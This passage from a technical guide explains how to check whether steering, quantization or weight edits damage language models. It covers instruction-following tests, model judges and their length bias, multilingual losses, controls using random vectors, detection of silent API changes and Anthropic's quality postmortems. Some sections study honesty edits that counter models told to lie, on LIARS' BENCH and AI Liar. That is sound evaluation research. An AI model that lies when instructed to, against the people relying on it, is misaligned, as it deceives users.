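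In a conversation, the model's earlier replies are part of the context, so damage can grow from turn to turn. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* steered Llama-3.3-70B towards compassion in 40 conversations of ten turns each, while a system prompt told the model to be dismissive. With a method that added the same vector to every token, the share of repeated 4-grams (four-word sequences) within a reply rose from about 4% on the first turn to about 18% by turn 9, and coherence declined. A test of only the first reply would have missed this rise. Another method, which made smaller corrections to tokens that needed less, showed no such rise.

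Length limits can hide these failures. Yang and colleagues capped replies at 128 tokens for the judge-graded measures in SteerScope, their suite of 15 steering measures. That is too short to show a loop that starts in the third paragraph. The study of Llama-3.3-70B allowed 1,024 tokens, but replies under the strongest compassion steering averaged about 1,000, so many of them were probably cut off.

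### IFEval: constraints that a program can check

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about form. Each of its 541 prompts sets a task and adds one or more constraints, such as a minimum number of words, a ban on commas or a required closing sentence. A program checks each constraint separately and does not grade the reply's content.

Strict scoring checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks versions that leave out the first line, the last line, the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, or any combination of these. It counts a constraint as met if any version meets it, so the model doesn't lose marks for opening with "Sure, here is your letter".

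The researcher can then calculate prompt-level accuracy, which is the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint, and instruction-level accuracy, which is the share of individual constraints it met. Here are three invented prompts.

| Task | Constraints | Met, strict | Met, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter about a broken boiler | At least 150 words; no commas; a set closing sentence | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
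| A poem about rain | All in lower case; the word "grey" at least twice | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| A list of rivers | Only JSON, a data format | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Prompt-level accuracy | | 33% | 67% |
| Instruction-level accuracy | | 67% | 83% |

The list of rivers failed strict scoring because the model wrote "Here is the list:" above the data. If an intervention lowers strict accuracy but not loose accuracy, the model has probably started adding such remarks or formatting. That may matter to someone who feeds the output into another program, but it is much less serious than being unable to produce the data.

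Prompt-level accuracy falls faster when prompts have several constraints. If a model's chance of meeting each constraint drops from 90% to 85%, its chance of meeting three independent ones drops from 73% to 61%. SteerScope uses prompt-level strict accuracy, the harshest of the four scores.

IFEval detects when a model has lost control over the form of its answers, which multiple-choice tests and perplexity can easily miss. It doesn't check whether an answer makes sense or stays on topic. A reply that repeats "I am cold." fifty times and then adds the closing sentence meets all three constraints on the boiler letter, and so does a fluent letter about a stolen car.

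Some damage can raise the score. A model that has trouble stopping will meet more minimum-length requirements, but it will fail more maximum-length requirements and more instructions to end with a particular sentence. A researcher can catch this by reporting accuracy separately for each type of constraint, although the test still covers only the form of the answer.

### Generated mathematics

In mathematics, a program can check the content as well, because the answer is usually a number.

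Dutta and colleagues found that 8-bit and 4-bit quantization by one method flipped 12–30% of answers on GSM8K but only 2–4% on TriviaQA, whose questions have short answers. GSM8K's longer solutions are one likely reason, but TriviaQA was also easier for these models (they got about 80% right), which by itself tends to reduce flips.

The problems therefore have to be hard enough to reveal damage. SteerScope uses only level 1 of MATH, where Vitenko's steered model lost no accuracy, so its maths score may well understate the damage to reasoning. Very hard problems would be no better for a small model, because its score can't fall if it solved none of them to begin with. The most useful problems are those the original model usually, but not always, solves.

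### Graded conversations

Most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, so a program can't mark the reply. MT-Bench has a second language model grade the replies out of 10. Each of its 80 questions has a follow-up, which often refers back to the tested model's first answer.

Dutta and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade quantized chat models from 2023. In the table below, the first two columns of quantized models come from one method, and the last column covers two other 4-bit methods.

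| Model | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit | Other 4-bit versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.38 | 6.38 | 6.32 | 6.02, 6.02 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.52 | 6.54 | 6.81 | 6.46, 6.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.43 | 7.06 | 7.02 | 6.80, 6.94 |
| Yi-6B | 6.19 | 5.94 | 5.84 | 5.75, 6.10 |
| Yi-34B | 7.39 | 7.22 | 7.19 | 7.16, 7.05 |

GPT-4's grade for Llama-2-70B fell from 7.43 to 7.02 at 4 bits, although the model's MMLU accuracy stayed within 1% of the original's. But Llama-2-13B's grade rose from 6.52 to 6.81 under the same method, and to 6.86 under a different, 8-bit method. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in the grading.

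That explanation applies to losses as well. If the change in each question's average grade had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error over 80 questions would be 0.22 points. The 70B model's drop of 0.41 would then be less than two standard errors, and the test could reliably detect only drops of about 0.56 or more. On the same assumption, the drops of 1.6 to 1.9 points that Ko and colleagues and Stickland and colleagues found after unlearning and steering were far too large to be noise.

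The case that the 70B model was really damaged doesn't rest on that one number, since all eleven quantized versions of Llama-2-70B and Yi-34B scored below their originals. These results aren't independent, though, because every version of a model is compared with the same original, and a lucky grade for that original would make them all look worse. The researcher can check for this by having the original answer the questions again and grading the new answers.

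The losses were also larger on the follow-up questions, reaching 10% for Llama-2-70B and 5% for Yi-34B. Errors carried over from the first reply could explain this, though Dutta and colleagues also describe the follow-ups as harder.

They then read the 70B model's answers and found problems with the quantized versions on about 30 prompts. The 4-bit model was asked for a story that opened with a given sentence, but it opened with something else. When asked to start every sentence with the letter A, it wrote disconnected sentences and capitalised the second word of each. When converting numerical ratings to letters, it gave 8.2 a B but 8.0 a B+. They acknowledge that their reading was subjective, but anyone can verify these mistakes, and a program could have caught the first two.

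### Noise and bias in model judges

SteerScope uses the same judge (GPT-4o-mini) and grading instructions as AxBench, an earlier steering benchmark. In AxBench's test of the judge, five people each graded 30 steered replies. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.57 between the human raters and 0.58 between the judge and the humans. The judge therefore agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with one another, at least on this small sample from one model.

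Averaging over many replies reduces random disagreement, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias. Correlation with human grades doesn't reveal such a bias either, because adding half a point to every grade would leave the correlation unchanged. In a degradation check, a constant bias cancels out because the same judge grades both models. The bias matters when an intervention changes a feature of the replies that the judge favors or penalizes.

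Changes in answer length can distort the scores, because model judges often rate longer answers higher. The compassion steering described above nearly tripled the length of replies, so a judge with this bias could overrate rambling answers. If an intervention makes answers shorter, the same bias can make a harmless change look like damage.

The order of two answers can also influence a judge that compares them side by side. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* randomised the order in a tournament between steering strengths, and the ranking closely matched the one from separate grades out of 100. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the grading scale. But the same model judged both tests, so a preference for long answers could have affected both.

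The grading instructions also determine which damage can lower the grade. SteerScope tells its relevance judge to grade only whether a reply is on topic, and to ignore grammar, coherence and how informative the reply is. It tells its fluency judge to ignore relevance and completeness. A fluent reply on the right topic can get full marks from both judges even if every fact in it is wrong.

### Comparing answers in pairs

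AlpacaEval gives two models the same open-ended instructions and has a judge choose the better of each pair of answers. Researchers often compare a new model with a fixed reference model. For a degradation check, the original model is a better reference, because a win rate of 50% then means the judge preferred neither model overall.

The length-controlled version fits a statistical model of how length affects the judge's choices and estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This removes much of the length bias, but the score doesn't fall just because a model's answers are too long, so the researcher still has to count tokens to detect that.

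AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of at most about 1.8 points, and the smallest reliably detectable drop is about 4.4 points. A win rate of 40% could mean that one answer in five is ruined while the rest are as good as before (0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), or that most answers have become very slightly worse. Reading the lost comparisons is the quickest way to tell which has happened.

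The pairwise test can reveal damage that barely changes separate grades. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* also steered Llama-3.3-70B away from toxicity by adding a fixed vector. At strength 3, the average coherence grade was 90.5 out of 100, compared with 93.5 for the unsteered model under a benign system prompt. But on AlpacaEval, the steered model's win rate against the original fell from 37% at strength 1 to 6% at strength 3 and 1% at strength 4.

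The two tests used different prompts and steered at different layers (26 for the grades and 29 for AlpacaEval), so they don't measure exactly the same model. The coherence judge also graded mainly language and structure, while a judge choosing the better of two answers can also consider their content. A win rate of 6% doesn't show how bad the answers were, because the rate would be close to zero even if every answer were only slightly but noticeably worse than the original model's.

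### Fluency and relevance in steered Gemma models

Yang and colleagues used SteerScope to test 23 methods of making two Gemma-2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters) mention a given concept in their answers. The table shows how much five of the methods lowered the relevance and fluency of the larger model's answers, each scored from 0 to 2. A-PSR, HyperSteer and ReFT-r1 learn how to steer from training examples. DiffMean adds a difference between average activations.

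| Method | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt, no steering | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| DiffMean | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| HyperSteer | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.91 | 1.27 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

For all four steering methods, relevance fell more than fluency. The steered models could still write well, but their answers had less to do with what the user had asked. Measuring only fluency would have missed most of this loss.

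Some of the lost relevance may come from the task rather than from damage to the model. A cruder prompt, used without steering, told the larger model to include the concept even if it had nothing to do with the question. Relevance fell by 0.51 because the model followed this instruction, while fluency rose slightly. Low relevance on prompts where the steering should have no effect would be much better evidence of damage.

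Stronger steering generally did more damage, but some weak vectors raised the smaller model's MMLU accuracy. When Yang and colleagues reversed those vectors, the gains disappeared or turned into losses, so the effect depended on the direction of the disturbance as well as its size. A small gain at low strength is no reason to expect the model to tolerate a stronger setting.

Which methods did the most damage also depended on the measure. The measures' rankings of the methods agreed only partly on the smaller model. They agreed better on the larger one, except that refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most other measures. Yang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model started with too little ability for shared damage to show up across several tests.

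On the larger model, A-PSR raised the grade for expressing the concept by 1.30 out of 2, while the eleven side-effect measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the tailored prompt without a larger average side effect. This result depends somewhat on how the measures are weighted. When Yang and colleagues drew random weights that heavily favored a few measures, some method beat the tailored prompt on both counts in about 8% of draws for the larger model and 11% for the smaller one.

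### Other languages and human raters

Steering reduced relevance more in other languages than in English for 22 of the 23 methods on the larger Gemma model, and reduced fluency more for 16. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength by its results in English, which may explain part of the gap. That can't explain the whole gap, because some methods had no strength to choose. One of these was fine-tuning with small adapters, which lost 0.19 in relevance in English and 0.51 in the other languages.

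The true losses could be larger. AxBench's small comparison with human raters is weak evidence that GPT-4o-mini can recognise awkward Korean. The grading instructions also don't specify the language of the answer, so a model that answered a Korean question in good English might get full marks for relevance and fluency.

Human raters have found much more damage in quantized models than automatic scores showed. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio and colleagues (2024) tested quantized models on translated versions of MMLU, school maths problems and a translation benchmark. They also used a model judge and had people rate answers to difficult, realistic prompts. The human raters reported losses of 16.6% and 16.0%, which the automatic metrics "severely underestimate". Even by the automatic metrics, damage tended to be greater in languages with less training data and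 in those that don't use the Latin alphabet.

A later study, *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025), quantized Llama 3.3 70B using sample text to decide which weights to store more precisely. On translated versions of MixEval, an automatically scored benchmark, English sample text did not disproportionately lower the scores in other languages, and using sample text in those languages didn't significantly help.

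The two findings are compatible because they concern different models and quantization methods, and because the later study relied on the kind of automatic score that Marchisio and colleagues found insensitive. According to the later study itself, only native speakers could properly judge how natural the text sounds. For a safety intervention on a model with many users writing in languages other than English, a few hundred answers rated by native speakers who don't know which model wrote each answer could be more informative than another translated exam.

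### When MMLU is the most sensitive test

Generated answers don't always reveal damage sooner than MMLU. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* ran MMLU, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval on the same steered models and describes MMLU as the most sensitive of the three. Llama-3.3-70B scored 82.2% on MMLU without steering. The table shows its score at the strength chosen for each method, with approximate figures calculated from rounded score losses.

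| Method | Steered towards honesty | Steered towards compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: adds the same vector to every token | about 69% | about 75% |
| Target: moves tokens below a boundary to one set value | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Mirror: moves tokens below the boundary in proportion to their distance from it | 78.9% | 82.1% |

According to the paper, the target method lost 16 points because it also corrected neutral text in the exam questions. The mirror method does less harm because it moves a token in proportion to its distance below the boundary. If a neutral token lies 0.1 units below, the mirror method at the chosen strength of 4 moves it by 2 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.8 units. The target method moves it to the set value, which may be many units away, so a token just below the boundary gets almost as large a push as a clearly dishonest one.

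Results from a second model support this explanation. On Qwen3.6-27B, the target method changed the MMLU score by no more than about 0.6 points when steering towards honesty. The researchers conclude that the large fall comes from where the boundary lies in Llama, not from the method in general. A more direct test would be to lower the boundary in Llama until it excluded neutral text and check whether the score recovered.

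The written answers showed fewer signs of damage. The researchers accepted only settings that kept coherence at 90% or more of its level under an honest system prompt. The target method passed, scoring 87 out of 100 compared with 95 under the prompt, at the same setting that lowered the MMLU score by 16 points. But the coherence grades came from scenarios about admitting mistakes, not from exam questions. Scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench did fall for this method.

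Calling one test the "most sensitive" is slightly awkward, because a loss of 16 points on MMLU has no exact equivalent in MT-Bench grades or win rates. MMLU also has far more questions than MT-Bench, so it can detect a smaller change for that reason alone. Scores on a pairwise test can also fall sharply, as in the toxicity experiment, where the win rate on AlpacaEval fell to 1%.

Still, a fall of this size shows that MMLU can detect some damage from steering. It is weaker at detecting damage that develops only over a long answer. Here, the steering acted on every token, including those in the exam questions, so it could disturb the model before the model wrote anything. If the steering had acted only on the model's replies, a forced-choice score would not have changed.

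Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, also found damage with multiple-choice tests. They averaged accuracy on MMLU and three other benchmarks for models steered in four ways. Two methods that steer along the main direction of variation in the activations consistently lowered the average. Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues introduced, often left the Llama models' scores almost unchanged. FaithSteer-BENCH measures both the intended behaviour and general ability by multiple choice, so its results don't show whether those models could still write a good answer.

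## Trying the checks on known damage, and reading results that disagree

MMLU was the most sensitive test for one steered Llama model, but it missed layer removals that ruined written mathematics. A researcher can't know in advance which case a new intervention will resemble. One way to find out is to damage the original model on purpose and run the checks on it. If a check shows no loss in the damaged model, an unchanged score after the real intervention is weak evidence that the intervention did no harm.

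### Damaging the model in steps

The researcher first runs the original model through every check several times to see how much each result varies when nothing has changed. The researcher then damages the model by an adjustable amount, for example by adding random noise to the weights, storing them in fewer bits, or applying random steering vectors at the same layer and tokens as the real one. The researcher doubles the strength at each step until the model plainly fails, and runs every check at each step with the prompts and sample sizes planned for the real test. For each check, the researcher records the weakest damage that moves the result beyond its rerun noise and sampling error. A single random vector may be unusually harmful or harmless, so it is better to draw about five at each step and require the check to flag at least four.

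Here is an invented example. Bold marks values outside the noise.

| Length of random vector | Mean KL (nats) | Rise in perplexity | Change on 570 MMLU questions | Looping answers, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | 0.001 | 0.0% | +0.2 points | 2 |
| 1 | **0.003** | 0.2% | −0.2 points | 3 |
| 2 | **0.009** | 0.8% | +0.4 points | 2 |
| 4 | **0.033** | **3.3%** | −0.7 points | 4 |
| 8 | **0.13** | **14%** | −1.9 points | **31** |
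| 16 | **0.51** | **67%** | **−9.1 points** | **240** |

Suppose the real steering vector has a length of 8 and lowers the MMLU score by 1 point, which isn't statistically significant. This result can't rule out serious damage, because the table shows that random vectors of that length made 6% of answers loop while the MMLU score stayed within its noise. If only 3 of the steered model's 500 answers loop, that is much better evidence against serious damage, because the loop count did detect damage from random vectors of this length.

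TinyChange, a set of slightly damaged models, can save some of the work of making damaged models to test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) made 58 variants of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They removed between 0.1% and 100% of the weights, added varying amounts of noise, or fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps on ordinary conversations.

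These kinds of damage, like the noise that Helcig and colleagues added to weights, affect nearly every prompt, so they can't show whether a check would detect damage to one prompt in 200. To test that, the researcher can replace a known share of the original model's answers with answers from a ruined model and see how large the share must be before the average grade falls detectably. Similarly, to test whether a check detects failure to stop, the researcher can lower the probability of the token that ends an answer.

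### What a random direction controls for

A steering vector can do harm because any push of that size disturbs the model, or because its direction interferes with something the model uses. Researchers can estimate the harm from size alone by testing random vectors of the same length. If the real vector lowers accuracy by 5 points and random ones lower it by 4, most of the harm comes from the size of the push, and the researcher should try a weaker one. If random vectors lower accuracy by only half a point, the direction is the problem, and building the vector from different examples may help.

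This comparison needs more than one random vector. If the real vector were no more harmful than a random one, it would still have a 1 in 4 chance of doing more harm than all three random vectors in a set like Vitenko's. With 19 random vectors, the chance falls to 1 in 20.

The method for choosing random vectors also matters. A vector drawn evenly from all directions may point mostly where the model's activations hardly vary, so it could be an unusually gentle control. Yang and colleagues instead split their training examples at random and take the difference between the two groups' average activations, which gives a direction in which real activations do vary. This difference tends to be short, so researchers who want to match the size of the push have to rescale it.

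The equivalent control for a weight edit changes randomly chosen weights of similar magnitude. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues did this, the rate of lying changed by only 0.3 points, so general disturbance doesn't explain why their real edit made models more honest.

They also measured the edit's side effects on MMLU questions that the original models had answered correctly. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points with the random weights, by 8.1 points with the real edit at its initial settings, and by 12.9 points at its final settings. Even the 3.4-point drop may not be damage, because the models sampled their answers. An unedited model would probably also get some of these questions wrong on a second attempt, and the set contained no wrong answers that could become right. Rerunning the unedited model would have shown how much of the loss came from resampling.

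### Detecting silent changes in deployed models

Companies that run models for others sometimes change them without saying so. Users can't inspect the weights, so researchers have developed tests that compare a model's outputs over time or between providers. This work includes some of the most direct comparisons of how well different checks detect small changes.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared text sampled from two versions of a model. It used the same 25 Wikipedia extracts for both, collected from each version about ten continuations of each extract, and counted the positions at which two continuations had the same token. If continuations from the same version match more often than continuations from different versions, the versions probably differ. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (altering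 a model's word choices so that its text can be recognised later). It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected fine-tuning on code, even though all the prompts came from Wikipedia.

In the summer of 2024, they applied the test to 31 commercial versions of Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. But different output isn't necessarily worse. On a set of programming problems, the measured distance between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Some pairs were far apart in output because one version wrote incorrect code and the other wrote gibberish, though both solved fewer than 10% of the problems.

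Chauvin and colleagues used the log-probabilities that some providers return. They sent each version the letter "x" ten times, requested one token of output each time, and compared the average log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They tested this method against two others on TinyChange. The AUC in the table is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher value than the original compared with itself, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The third column gives the smallest share of removed weights at which the AUC was reliably at least 0.9.

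| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Smallest pruning detected | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 0.1% or less | $0.14 |
| 100 MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 6% | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 50% | $146 |

To get their surprisingly good MMLU result, Chauvin and colleagues had each model answer every question ten times, took the absolute change in accuracy on each question, and averaged these changes. If five out of 100 questions go from always right to always wrong and five others do the opposite, this measure is 0.10, while the net change in accuracy is zero. This method turns MMLU into a distance metric, so we can learn little from the result about how sensitive an ordinary MMLU score is.

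All three methods had trouble detecting adapters. After 256 steps, adapter training had moved one model's weights about as far as a single step of full fine-tuning. Both used the same learning rate, which was much lower than researchers typically use for adapters, so an adapter trained at a typical rate may be easier to detect.

The low cost allowed them to monitor 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, but no provider confirmed the details of any. Their method doesn't show whether a change is an improvement or damage, and because it uses only one token, it can miss a change that only affects the point at which answers end.

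*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect small changes without log-probabilities. The method is to find prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place, then sample at the lowest temperature the provider allows. Sampling at temperature *T* divides the logits by *T* before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature favors the top token. At a temperature of 0.01, a shift of 0.02 nats between two tied tokens changes the odds from 50:50 to 88:12, but at a temperature of 1 it changes them only to 50.5:49.5. If one token leads by 2 nats, a shift this small has no visible effect at low temperature, because the model still picks that token every time.

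The method finds near-ties by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It performed about as well as the best methods that use log-probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as other tests that use only output tokens. It's a good way to check whether an intervention is completely inactive on ordinary prompts, but a poor way to look for damage. At a near-tie, the original model gave the top options almost equal probability, so a change in which one wins is especially likely to be harmless.

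### Three faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

A more sensitive test would have helped Anthropic in August and early September 2025, when three faults made some of Claude's answers worse (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). None of the faults was a deliberate change to the model.

Starting on August 5, the earliest fault sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. An unrelated change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a much worse experience than the average user.

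On August 25, a configuration error on one type of hardware began to give high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some got obvious syntax errors in code. New code deployed the same day triggered a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the hardware. The fault sometimes excluded the most probable token when the system chose the next one, depending on unrelated details such as how many requests the system processed together.

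Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small trial deployments. It says that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that marks only the final answer would give full marks for a correct answer even if the solution had a stray Thai word in the middle. The company also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

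A small share of bad answers is hard to detect in an average. At a rate of 0.8%, the routing fault could have lowered a benchmark score by at most 0.8 points, even if it had ruined every answer it affected. That is close to the smallest drop that the full MMLU benchmark can detect when 10% of answers flip.

Some of these faults were also in parts of the system that many checks don't examine. If the model's probabilities are right but the software picks the wrong token, perplexity and KL won't change. A benchmark run on a separate test server won't detect that the live system is sending requests to the wrong place. Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live system, and it added a test for unexpected characters. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions of the system from broken ones, which is the purpose of testing a check on known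 damage.

A narrow set of evaluations missed a problem again in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company had added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write at most 25 words between uses of software tools. Several weeks of testing showed no loss. After users complained, one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop for two versions of Claude, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. One bad result among many can be chance, but the drop in both versions makes that less likely. Another fault in the same period made Claude forget its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Code reviews and automated tests missed it because they had not covered that case well enough.

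### Benchmarks level, KL raised

This is the normal result for quantized models over a wide range of compression. Helcig and colleagues found that, depending on the model, benchmark accuracy could stay within its usual run-to-run variation down to an average of 3.3 bits per weight. Keeping the average total variation distance at or below 0.01 required 5 to 6 bits per weight.

The extra KL after a safety intervention may come from harmless rewording, from gains and losses that cancel out, or from damage to something the benchmarks don't test. The researcher can start by looking at where the KL is highest. If it is concentrated in the opening words, the model may have changed only how it begins its answers, or it may have started to refuse. Reading twenty of those answers will usually show which. If the KL is concentrated in one language or subject, the researcher should next run a benchmark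 in that area.

Counting token flips at positions where the original model gave its first choice a probability above 0.9 also helps, because these flips are unlikely to be swaps between equally good synonyms. Helcig and colleagues compared two ways of rounding Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits and found that the cruder one flipped up to three times as many tokens as the other. The ratio was largest where the original model had been most certain. On MMLU-Pro, the cruder version kept 82.5% of the original's accuracy and the other kept 88.4%. If an intervention causes many confident flips, the researcher should let the modified model continue from some of them and grade the results.

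### KL low, generation broken

The damage may affect only a few prompts or positions, such as the end of an answer. Small errors may also build up as the model writes, which teacher forcing doesn't show. Or the two tests may not have run the same model, for example because the steering was active during generation but not during the KL measurement.

The researcher should first generate answers with the original model using the same software and settings. If those answers are broken too, the intervention isn't the cause. If they are fine, the researcher should run both models over the modified model's broken answers with teacher forcing and compute the KL again. A high value suggests that the modified model behaves normally on the original's text but goes wrong on its own text. If the value is low, the original might also have continued badly once the answer had gone wrong, so the researcher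 should look for the position where the trouble began.

The modified model's loss on its own answers can reveal a fault in the software that picks tokens. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Correct sampling gives an average loss of 0.33 nats at this position, but if the software drops the more probable token, as in Anthropic's compiler fault, the loss is always 2.3 nats. An average loss well above what the model's probabilities imply, after allowing for the sampling settings, therefore suggests that the software is at fault rather than the intervention.

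### Perplexity better, instruction following worse

Perplexity on web text can fall while instruction following gets worse if the intervention undoes part of a chat model's training, makes an overconfident model less certain, or trains the model on text similar to the test text.

If the model has lost its chat training, its perplexity on answers sampled from the original chat model should rise. If the base model is available, the researcher can also check whether the modified model's predictions are closer to the base model's predictions than the original chat model's were.

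The other two explanations need different tests. To test whether the original model was overconfident, the researcher can divide all of its logits by one constant, chosen on separate text. If this improves perplexity about as much as the intervention did, lower confidence is enough to explain the gain, though not the loss in instruction following. To test whether the gain came from training on text similar to the evaluation text, the researcher can repeat the measurement on a different kind of text. If this explanation is right, the gain should shrink or disappear.

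### Generated answers pass, MMLU falls

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues accepted an edit only if perplexity stayed within 15% of the original model's, the model still answered honestly when told to, and it did not favor "true" or "false" as an answer. The accepted edits nevertheless lowered forced-choice MMLU accuracy by an average of 3.4 points across five models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.4 points, and Qwen2.5-3B lost 0.7, which is within sampling error for the 2,000 questions used.

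They then chose the settings again, for their method and the alternatives, with a limit on the loss in MMLU accuracy. The table shows their method's lead, in points, over the best alternative on two tests of how well each method makes models answer honestly when ordered to lie.

| Largest MMLU loss allowed | Lead on LIARS' BENCH | Lead on AI Liar |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| 5 points | 9.9 | 5.4 |
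| 2 points | 7.7 | 6.5 |

The lead grew because the limit also ruled out some of the other methods' best settings, so the larger lead doesn't mean that the limit made the edited models more honest. Steering had lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy by 8.3 points, almost as much as the edit had. The edit therefore still leads when MMLU accuracy has to be preserved.

A broader test of generated answers would also have caught this damage. On IFEval, the edited models lost 6.2 points on average, with Llama losing 9.8 and Phi-4-mini 12.0. Phi had lost only 3.0 points on MMLU, so anyone relying on MMLU alone would have underestimated the harm to that model. The generated answers passed the original checks because those checks mostly tested honesty.

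In other cases, the lower score may come from forced-choice scoring itself. An intervention that makes the model choose the letter A more often lowers the score without removing any knowledge. The researcher can test for this by shuffling the options and re-asking the questions. If the losses depend on the letter of the correct answer and not on its content, the model has a letter bias. The researcher can also have both models write out their answers to the same questions. If the modified model does as well as the original, the loss probably comes from the scoring format.

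If the loss remains, short factual questions without answer options can show whether the model has lost knowledge. For a steering method, the researcher can also turn the steering off while the model reads the question and on while it answers. If the written score recovers, that suggests the steering disturbs how the model reads the question.

A researcher can undo parts of a weight edit to see which ones cause the loss. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues selected 4% of the weights in each matrix, but at most a fifth of these met their main criterion, that the weight's input be much more active under instructions to answer falsely. The rest were included only to fill the quota. Editing only the weights that met the criterion gave the same average honesty on LIARS' BENCH (85.0%) and reduced the MMLU loss from 3.4 to 2.7 points, but it lowered the honest rate on AI Liar from 79.3% to 77.1%.
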